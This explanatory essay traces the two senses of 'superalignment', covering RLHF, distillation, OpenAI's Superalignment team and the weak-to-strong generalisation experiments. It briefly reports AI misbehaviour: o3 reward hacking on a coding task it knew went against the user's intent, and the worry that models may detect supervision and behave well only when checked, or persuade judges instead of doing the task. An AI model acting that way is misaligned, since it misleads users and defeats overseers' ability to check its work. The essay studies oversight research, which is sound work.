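# What "superalignment" means, and how the word is used in work on weak-to-strong generalisation

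## Background: alignment, human supervision and model-to-model training

*Superalignment* is a term from artificial intelligence (AI) research. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced it in 2023, and researchers have since used it in two quite different ways. The word builds on an older term, *alignment*, and both uses rely on ideas about how people train AI models and how one model can help train another.

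### Alignment and capability

*AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes the aim of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It emphasises a system's objectives more than its capabilities, which are the things the system can do, such as translate a letter or find a bug in a program.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a good example of how the two come apart. OpenAI had trained it to predict how a piece of web text continues. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave it a short program and asked what one of the lists in the code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, A to D, and chose none of them. In about half of its attempts it did answer the question, so the failure was not simply a lack of skill.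 (Ouyang and colleagues picked this question because it illustrates the point, so it is no guide to how often GPT-3 went wrong.)

The odd reply is a reasonable prediction, since many web pages follow a program with a quiz about it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that if you ask GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go into relativity and the Big Bang, because it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

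Failure to understand the request is a less plausible explanation for newer models' behaviour than for GPT-3's. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on a programming task. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

### Learning from human feedback

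Ouyang and colleagues narrowed the gap in GPT-3 with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing examples of good answers. The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-3 on these examples, meaning they continued training it on a much smaller and more specific dataset.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked several answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises that number for answers people preferred and lowers it for those they liked less. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training procedure adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaced the contractors in this step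 because they could not have rated answers quickly enough.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons at equal size. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. The comparisons used requests from OpenAI's customers, and they show clearly that alignment can make a model more useful without making it larger.

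Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a particular group of people, not with human values in general. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and they worked from instructions that the researchers had written.

### When people cannot judge the answers

All of this depends on human judgement. The reward model learns which answers people preferred, and those preferences are a good guide to which answers are right only when people can tell. When they cannot, an answer that only looks right earns the same reward as one that is right, and training will reinforce either. METR similarly worries that a model may learn to convince its judge instead of doing what the user wanted.

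*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the program does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. Asking the model would not solve the problem, because they could not reliably tell whether it answers questions about the program honestly.

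In 2023 that was a thought experiment, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real change of that size. Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The change added just over a million lines in 11 days. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far faster than anyone reads code. Sumner did look through output as it arrived, but his confidence in the result came mainly from an existing test suite with about a million checks, and from separate instances of Claude told to find faults in each change. He reports 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), all since fixed, though there may be others that nobody has noticed. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

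Bun was an easier case than the one Burns and colleagues have in mind. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so tests could answer most questions without anyone reading the code. A wholly new program of the same length would have no existing version to test against. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) also distinguish the volume of AI output from its difficulty. They argue that volume alone can overwhelm human reviewers long before any of the output is beyond expert understanding. More reviewers would help with volume, at least in principle, but not with work that no expert can follow.

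For questions of supervision, a *superhuman model* is one whose outputs people cannot reliably judge on the tasks in question. The tasks need to be named because a model might be superhuman in this sense at writing very long programs but not at writing short letters.

### Teachers and students

Training labels need not come from people. One model, the *teacher*, can produce answers on which researchers train another, the *student*.

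Ordinarily the teacher is the better of the two. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the name *distillation* to a procedure for moving the knowledge of a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, and not just from its top answer. Shown a picture of a BMW, a good teacher gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the difference carries information about which things look alike. The trouble is that such probabilities are often too small to have much effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore enlarge them with a setting called the temperature, $T$. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $i$, the probability of that answer is

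$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If one answer's raw score is 10 higher than another's, it is about 22,000 times as probable at the usual $T = 1$. At $T = 20$ it is only about 1.65 times as probable, so the student can learn from both answers.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. Some of this gain might have come from any method of reducing overfitting, since the smaller network had none when trained alone. The researchers also tried removing every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected a single internal setting by tuning it on that same test set. It could only have learned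 about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

In distillation, a large model still usually teaches a smaller one. *Neural Network Conversion of Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes the typical teacher as a complex system and the student as a relatively small one that is meant to match or outperform the teacher.

Burns and colleagues reversed the direction by using a small model, the *weak supervisor*, to teach a much more capable one, the *strong student*. They wanted a jump in ability comparable to going from third-grade-level supervisors to twelfth-grade-level students. Earlier researchers had occasionally trained students at least as capable as the teacher, but those students started from random settings and also had access to correct labels.

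A small student does well by copying a large teacher faithfully. This is no longer the goal when the supervisor is weaker than the student, because a faithful copy would pick up all the supervisor's mistakes and make no use of the student's greater ability. Researchers train models this way because a person supervising a superhuman model would be in the weak supervisor's position. Burns and colleagues call the general problem, in which a weaker supervisor (human or model) oversees a more capable learner, the *weak-to-strong learning problem*. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* is their name for the finding, in the small-model version of this problem, that the strong student can outperform the supervisor whose labels it learned from.

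### Eliciting, teaching and better oversight

Burns and colleagues' explanation of how a student could do better than its labels depends on the difference between *elicitation*, which gets a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, and teaching, which adds something new. The network that learned to recognise 3s from its teacher's probabilities is a case of teaching. InstructGPT is closer to elicitation. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and gave as a reason that the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. That figure does not show where any particular skill came from, but OpenAI's claim is consistent with GPT-3 answering the question about the code half the time before any training on human feedback.

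Burns and colleagues hope for the same with stronger models. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the weak supervisor only needs to bring that out. They present this as an intuition, and it is much less clear whether it holds for a skill that no human has ever displayed.

*Scalable oversight* methods improve the supervision people can give, so that less depends on the student generalising beyond poor labels. A person might ask one model to criticise another's answer, or use a model to break a hard question into parts small enough to check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also lists debate, in which competition between models brings out information a weaker judge might miss.

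Definitions of the field vary in breadth. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its purpose as designing protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one, which also covers weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues treat such training as separate, a useful distinction because improving a supervisor and getting good results from a bad one are different achievements and need different evidence. Bodkin and colleagues state that no leading AI laboratory has been documented using such oversight protocols in production. The Claude reviewers in the Bun rewrite look rather similar, but their objections went mainly to other instances of Claude for fixing and served only partly to help a person judge the code.

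### The other technical meaning of "alignment"

Machine-learning researchers also use "alignment" to mean making the representations or outputs of two things match. This sense has nothing to do with human values, and it can apply equally to a system built to do harm. In a typical case, a model turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the model until a photograph of a dog and the words "a photograph of a dog" give similar lists. Researchers then say that the images and the text are aligned.

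Distillation is alignment in this matching sense because it brings the student's outputs close to the teacher's. A strong model trained to match a weak one can therefore correctly be described as aligned with it, whether or not either model does what people intend.

"Superalignment" has two senses. In the *conventional sense*, it means making superhuman AI systems (those more capable than people) act in line with human intent or values. In the *transfer sense*, it means passing a capability, or robustness (for example, keeping outputs correct when someone has altered the inputs to cause errors), from a weaker model to a stronger one. The transfer sense applies even when neither model is superhuman and no human value is involved.

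## The conventional meaning: aligning AI systems more capable than people

OpenAI introduced the word on 5 July 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*. They posed the problem as a question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?"

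### What OpenAI announced

Leike and Sutskever argued that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar techniques won't scale to superintelligence. This argument is more convincing for some tasks than others, since people can often check an answer they could not have produced, such as a completed sudoku.

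A footnote mentions two other assumptions that might fail. One is that models will keep generalising well after deployment, and the other is that they will remain unable to detect and undermine supervision during training. If the second fails, more knowledgeable supervisors would not be enough, because a model that can tell when someone is checking it could behave well only then.

In another footnote, Leike and Sutskever say they wrote about superintelligence rather than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to stress "a much higher capability level". AGI is the usual name for a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. Leike and Sutskever were very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so they chose the harder target.

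They gave the team four years to solve the problem. To succeed, the team had to find a solution that worked and also produce evidence and arguments that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers that it did.

The usual evidence would be a test with known answers, but nobody has the answers for a superhuman model. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing the system on simplified cases, checking whether a trend continues as tasks get harder, or asking panels of experts to review the output. I don't think any of these makes up for the lack of known answers.

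Simplified cases and trends come from tasks that people can still score, and the experts reviewing the system are assumed to be less capable than it is. Researchers would still need an argument that good results on tasks people can check should carry over to tasks they can't.

### The research programme

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as capable as a person, rather than align a superintelligence directly. OpenAI could then run this system on vast amounts of computing power and use its work to align more capable systems step by step. People would have to trust its results, so the team had to align it first. OpenAI listed five kinds of work for that purpose.

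Scalable oversight and generalisation both concern training. Work on generalisation studies how a model generalises from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. The team would then automatically search the trained model for bad behaviour (which OpenAI calls "robustness") and for problems in its internal workings ("automated interpretability"). In adversarial testing, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods detected the worst misalignment.

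Generalisation is therefore one of five items, and it is the one that Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments address. Even if a model trained on poor labels behaved as its supervisors intended on every task they could later check, we would still not know whether rare inputs cause harmful behaviour, or whether the available tests would detect a deceptive model.

Scalable oversight has a different weak point, the judge. Kim and colleagues ran debates in which one model argued for the correct answer to a question, another argued for a wrong answer, and a third picked the winner. With GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in all three roles, the judge was right 62.2% of the time. When a stronger model, GPT-4o, argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 60.3%, a drop that might be due to chance. When GPT-4o argued for the correct answer, accuracy was 67.5%, and it rose to 74.4% when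 GPT-4o was also the judge. Debate seems to work better with a more capable judge, which is discouraging because a person overseeing a superhuman system would be the least capable participant.

### Three parts of the definition

The problem OpenAI describes involves a system much smarter than people, the goal of making it follow human intent, and a shortage of supervision, because people cannot reliably judge what the system does. If any one of these is missing, the problem is a different one. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, but it is easy to supervise because anyone who knows the rules can see who won. A hospital with too few staff to check an ordinary model's notes has a shortage of supervision, but the model is not more capable than people. Making a superhuman system better at its tasks, without regard to what people want from it, is capability research.

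Later papers kept this outline but differed on the details. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reserves "superalignment" for *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which it defines as AI that surpasses people at everything. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) applies the word to current language models. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) adds that the values AI should be aligned with change over time, and *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disputes that people alone should set them.

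The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the problem, and so does *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), which studies how a person who does not know the correct answer can get it from systems that have it.

| Source | System | Target | Shortage of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Much smarter than humans | Human intent | People cannot reliably supervise it |
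| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Surpasses humans in all tasks and domains | Human values and safety requirements; in places also intentions | No direct human oversight or human-labelled data |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Surpasses humans in some capabilities | Human values and intentions | Human labels may be too simple, incomplete or wrong |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Largely surpasses humans in all tasks | Task competence and conformity to human values | Even the most capable person cannot supply training examples |
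| Mai and colleagues, 2025 | Superhuman | Human values, which change over time | Solutions are too complex to judge correctly or efficiently |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Much smarter than humans | Values that humans and AI shape together | Direct human supervision is infeasible |
| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026 | Much more intelligent than humans | Human values and intentions | People cannot consistently give accurate feedback on complex tasks |
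| Sornwanee, 2026 | Superhuman in several domains | The interest of the person using it | The system knows the answer and the person does not |

The entries on supervision cover two different difficulties, though they look similar. Ji and colleagues distinguish the cost of frequent human evaluation from the complexity of what the system does. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper covers the most extreme complexity, and its example is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

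A proof is an imperfect example because mathematicians regularly check proofs they could not have found. A computer can also verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, although people must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. No comparable procedure exists for checking whether a long plan respects human values.

Researchers also disagree about how superalignment relates to scalable oversight. OpenAI treated scalable oversight as one part of its superalignment programme. In their survey, Kim and colleagues treat it as a method and superalignment as the goal, while Mai and colleagues use the two terms for the same problem.

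### When competence becomes part of the target

Kim and colleagues give the most formal of these definitions. They distinguish a system's *capacity*, $C$, meaning the information, knowledge and skills inside it, from its *capability*, $U$, meaning how well it does on average across tasks. A single score measures how satisfactory an output is, and it counts both competence at the task and conformity to human values. For an AI system $A$ and a human $H$, with $C(A) \ge C(H)$, the system is aligned when

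$$U(A) \ge U(H), \qquad U(A) = \mathbb{E}_x[U_A(x)]$$

where $x$ is a task and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over tasks. In superalignment, $C(A)$ is far larger than $C(H)$. The problem is then to construct good training examples $\{(x_i, y_i)\}$, at minimal cost, for tasks $x_i$ that people cannot solve.

Under the definition, competence can make up for bad conduct. Suppose the score is the sum of competence and conformity, and a person gets 5 for each, or 10 in all. A system with 12 for competence and 1 for conformity gets 13 and counts as aligned. A different way of combining the two could rule this out, but the definition does not specify one. Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem, since a catastrophic failure on a rare task may hardly change the average unless its penalty is enormous.

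Kim and colleagues' practical proposal is more careful than their formula. They would train a series of increasingly capable models, look for harmful behaviour in each one under controlled conditions, and train that behaviour away before moving on to the next, so competence could not simply make up for poor conformity.

Their earlier survey also describes superalignment as both increasing a system's capability and aligning it. By that definition, a paper that reports only a gain in capability can look like progress on superalignment. *Safetywashing* (2024) records a related objection, that scalable oversight's goal of getting superhuman AI "to do what we want" is too broad and amounts to late-stage capabilities work. The paper lists this among "dubious" intuitive arguments, some of which support the other side. The objection is stronger against a definition that includes capability than against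 OpenAI's question, which is only whether a capable system follows human intent.

### Intent or values

OpenAI wrote "intent", while most of the later definitions mention values. Many researchers treat the two as nearly interchangeable. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) says the target is commonly described as "human intentions or values". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and says that AI systems are aligned with human values when they understand and realise people's true intentions.

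Alignment with a person's intent and alignment with human values conflict when that person wants something harmful. Suppose the head of a company tells a superhuman system to convince the public that a dangerous product is safe. A system aligned with that person's intent would do so, probably very well, while one aligned with human values would refuse and so fail to follow the intent of the person in charge. OpenAI's question leaves open whose intent the system should follow.

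Intent is the more modest target, because researchers can often ask a person what they meant and compare the answer with what the system did, without first settling any question of ethics. Sornwanee states the problem in similarly narrow terms. The person has one objective, the system may have another, and the harm of misalignment is what the person loses when the system pursues its own.

People can be wrong about what they want, though, especially when they do not understand what they are approving. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes human feedback as training on a supervisor's "immediate, superficial volition" rather than her *extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it longer. Extrapolated volition is a better target for a superhuman system, but it is much less simple than intent, because somebody has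 to decide how to extrapolate and the supervisor cannot check the result against what she wants now.

Aligning a system with human values would protect people other than the user, but researchers must first say what those values are. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) asked whether human values are consistent or conflict between individuals and between cultures. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values. It argues that methods which optimise for preferences rely on assumptions about human values, whether or not researchers state them. A model described as "aligned with human values" may therefore do little more than match the preferences someone happened to collect, such as those of the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT.

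The law is another possible target, and it has the advantage of already being written down. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that existing law was made by people for people, so it may be ineffective or inappropriate for superhuman agents. Such agents might also help make and enforce the law, and so shape the standard meant to constrain them.

Even a well-defined set of values may go out of date. Mai and colleagues worry that if people align only the first system, and each system then aligns a stronger one, people will soon have no way to pass on a change of mind. They propose using an AI of roughly human ability, which people regularly retrain on their current judgements. A superhuman planner breaks a hard task into smaller ones, the human-level AI solves and judges these, and the planner combines the results. A separate program checks whether the final answer is correct, and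 training rewards the planner based on both this check and the human-level AI's judgements.

A plan can go wrong even when each piece of it is fine. In Mai and colleagues' example, an AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of people. It can ask everyone for their preferences, find a restaurant they all like and book it. Or it can take the same three steps in a different order, booking a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looking for one that suits the whole group. Mai and colleagues hope that planners will learn to combine good pieces in good ways, but they present this as a hypothesis and report no test of it.

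Zeng and colleagues quote OpenAI's question, with "intentions" in place of "intent", and argue that imposing human values on a superintelligence is not enough. They expect such a system to be able and willing to improve on human-centred values, and to ask for rights such as privacy and dignity. Their alternative, *super co-alignment*, combines outside oversight with an attempt to give AI systems a sense of self and empathy, so that they care about people without being told to. Humans and AI would then work out shared values and keep revising them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a similar worry about permanent human control, and cites the warning that "unjust repression often leads to revolution".

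It is reasonable to expect human values to change, so Zeng and colleagues are right that a fixed list would be a poor target. But letting the system help choose its own standard makes misalignment much harder to detect, because a superhuman system could persuade people to adopt new values and then satisfy those. Zeng and colleagues also say that skill at understanding other minds could help an AI deceive and manipulate people. They would keep the final decision with humans, which reduces the danger but makes the arrangement less mutual than its name suggests. They propose a framework but offer no experimental evidence that a sense of self would make an AI system kinder.

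### How capable the system must be

The strictest accounts of superintelligence compare one system with everybody at once. Fortune (2024) described the team's subject as systems "more capable than the collective intelligence of all humans combined", and *Mammalian Value Systems* had earlier used a similar standard, the "sum total" of human abilities. Kim and colleagues compare performance task by task, and their condition is

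$$A_{\mathrm{ASI}}(T_i) \gg H(T_i) \quad \text{for all } T_i$$

where $A_{\mathrm{ASI}}(T_i)$ is the system's performance on task $T_i$ and $H(T_i)$ is human performance. Taken literally, a single exception is enough to disqualify a system. One that far surpassed every chemist and programmer but wrote mediocre poetry would not be superintelligent, although people would have just as much trouble supervising its chemistry.

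Zhou and colleagues require only some of a system's capabilities to exceed human ones, and they think this has already happened, for example in summarising text and predicting the results of neuroscience studies. These examples show that people can still judge the work of a model that outperforms them. A reader can compare a summary with the original text, and anyone can check a prediction against the study's result.

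Other definitions fall in between, and some vary within a single paper. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) refers both to systems that surpass people "in certain areas" and to those that outperform them "in most skills". *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) emphasises that experts can give only relatively weak guidance. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise requires the model to be stronger than human experts on tasks too complex for them to label, and describes the problem as learning from noisy labels.

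The 2026 rewrite of Bun shows why the choice of standard matters. Claude did not need to surpass people at everything to write more code than anyone could quickly check. The rewrite has nothing to do with superalignment by Kim and colleagues' standard, but it might qualify under Zhou and colleagues' looser one if speed counts as a capability. Some of the practical difficulty of overseeing AI systems can arise long before superintelligence under either standard.

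There is still a good reason to keep the threshold high. OpenAI warned in its announcement of human disempowerment and even extinction, and a system that is superhuman only at summarising reports is unlikely to cause either. With a low threshold, a modest result about such a system can sound like progress against those dangers.

Kim and colleagues argue that research cannot wait until a superintelligence exists, because by then it might control the systems people would need to intervene. If they are right, that is a strong reason to study less capable models now. It does not follow that those models are superintelligent, or that a method that works on them will work on a superintelligence.

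### The team and the word since 2023

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. On 17 May 2024, Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* that OpenAI no longer had a separate team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams. Axios described the team's job as making sure AGI does not turn on humankind, although Leike and Sutskever had specifically chosen to focus on superintelligence rather than AGI.

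Both leaders resigned that month, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled its commitment to give the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. By August, according to Fortune, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, three of the researchers behind the weak-to-strong experiments, had also left.

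None of this settled the research problem, and OpenAI's later team names are a poor guide to who works on it. The company created a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that this team was also disbanded and its seven employees moved to other teams. In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. These teams had different jobs from the Superalignment team, so their closure is weak evidence of whether OpenAI still works on the problem.

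The word is still in use, although the team no longer exists. Several of Zeng's colleagues work at the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses the phrase "the superalignment problem" in 2026 and credits OpenAI with the concept. Sornwanee describes much the same problem as the alignment of superintelligences, so a search for "superalignment" alone will miss some relevant work.

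Later papers credit superalignment to different people. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) credits the term to Leike and Sutskever, but Zhou and colleagues credit the concept to Burns and colleagues, whose paper appeared five months after the announcement. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) also credits the concept to Burns and colleagues, and gives the aim as aligning superhuman models with "human knowledge". This changes the aim considerably, because a system can know everything a chemist knows without sharing the chemist's scruples.

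Kim and colleagues' survey quotes a definition of superalignment as "supervising, controlling, and governing artificial superintelligence systems" and cites OpenAI's announcement as one of its sources. The announcement does not contain those words. They match the wording in *What is superalignment?*, an explainer Jonker and McGrath wrote for IBM, but the explainer's next sentence brings in human values and goals. Without that sentence, the definition doesn't specify what the control should achieve, so a dictator with firm control of a superintelligence would satisfy it.

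## The weak-to-strong experiment and how its authors related it to superalignment

OpenAI released the Superalignment team's first paper, by Burns and colleagues, on 14 December 2023. Since nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, the team had one language model supervise a stronger one.

### The procedure

In one of the tasks, a model reads a science question and a proposed answer, and has to judge whether the answer is correct. The researchers know the right judgement for every example. The experiment has four steps:

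1. The researchers split the examples in half and fine-tune a small model on the correct labels for the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as 0.7 for "correct", and some of them point the wrong way.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the small model's labels.
4. For comparison, they fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, which stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

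The experiment then scores all three models on the same test. The student was fine-tuned without ground-truth labels, so if it scores higher than its supervisor, it cannot have merely copied the supervisor's labels.

The fourth step would be impossible with a superhuman model, because nobody would have the correct labels. Burns and colleagues also repeatedly checked their methods against correct answers while developing them, which a person supervising a superhuman model could not do either. As a precaution, they kept the full GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

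The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared the same general design and training data. Training the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. They were base models, so OpenAI had trained them to predict text but had not yet applied human feedback. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

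### Performance gap recovered

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak performance}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the same large model gets 90% after training on correct labels. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5, so the student has closed half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, so a student at 54% would have a PGR of −0.2.

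Because PGR is a share, it does not measure how much accuracy the student gained. A supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give a PGR of 0.5. With a gap that small, a little noise in the test could change the PGR a lot.

A side experiment in image classification shows that the more accurate of two students can have the lower PGR. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old model with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two students built on newer vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so it left more of its ability unused and had a PGR of only 0.42.

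### The 2023 results

The main experiments covered three kinds of task. Burns and colleagues first tried plain fine-tuning, with no method to stop the student from copying mistakes.

The 22 language tasks included reading comprehension, common sense, sentiment and ethics. The researchers turned each task into yes-or-no questions, so guessing would be right half the time. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was much smaller, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

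In the chess puzzles, the model had to name the best move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students had lower PGR, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this decline, because it compares the student with its supervisor rather than with the same model before fine-tuning.

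The third task was reward modelling, which here meant picking which of two replies a person had preferred, using data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student.

Burns and colleagues found ways to improve on these figures, but none worked on every kind of task. In chess, it helped to train models in stages, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one. The same method gave small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they had more success when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which reply people preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR.

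### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor's answers, whether or not they are right. In the experiments, students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating its mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. Large students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned more of the supervisor's errors.

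Burns and colleagues therefore changed the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

For a question $x$, $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to the answer "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the probability the supervisor gives it. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a prediction that does not match its target. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which pulls the student towards the supervisor's label.

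The second term pulls the student towards its own predictions. The target $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's current prediction $f(x)$ rounded to 1 (yes) if it is above a threshold $t$, and to 0 (no) otherwise. The researchers adjusted $t$ for each batch so that half of the examples counted as "yes", which matched the proportion of examples in their data whose correct answer was "yes".

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answers count in training. It started at 0 and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore first learned the task from the supervisor, and its own answers counted only later.

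The two terms are equivalent to training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which a threshold of 0.5 turns into 1. Plain fine-tuning would push the student down towards 0.3, which is a "no". With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so training keeps the student's answer at "yes".

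With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues wrote in their announcement that GPT-4, when trained this way by a GPT-2-level model, typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with smaller students, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. This is not too surprising, since the second term makes the student more confident in its answers, right or wrong. That should help most when the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, which is more likely when the student is far more capable. The balancing step is also practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so the method does not carry over directly to writing essays or code.

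### A special case and an analogy

Burns and colleagues use "superalignment" in its conventional sense, as a short name for "aligning superhuman models". They relate their work to it by calling people's supervision of much smarter models a "special case" of the weak-to-strong learning problem, and their own experiment a "simple analogy" in which a weak model takes the person's place.

Drug testing has the same structure. Testing a drug on people and testing it on mice are both special cases of testing it on mammals. Researchers run the mouse trial because it is a useful analogy for the human one, but they would not report it as a human trial.

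None of the three statements implies that the experiment is itself superalignment. The definition requires a superhuman model, but the researchers could already mark the strong students' answers. The special-case relation puts human supervision of superhuman models inside a larger class, but the rest of that class need not be superalignment. And calling one thing an analogy for another implies that they are different.

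The weak-to-strong experiment also covers only part of superalignment. Burns and colleagues call the need for human supervision "a core challenge of superalignment", and OpenAI's wider programme included work that the experiment does not cover, such as searching trained models for hidden bad behaviour.

The wording is looser in places. Just after the definition, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" asks how "weak supervisors" can control models much smarter than they are. Out of context, that question describes the general problem and also fits a small model supervising GPT-4. According to the announcement, the new research direction allows researchers to "directly tackle a central challenge" of aligning superhuman models, but a caption further down reads "We cannot directly study this problem today". The caption is more accurate. Someone who had read only the first statement might easily take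 the experiment for a small piece of superalignment rather than an analogy to it.

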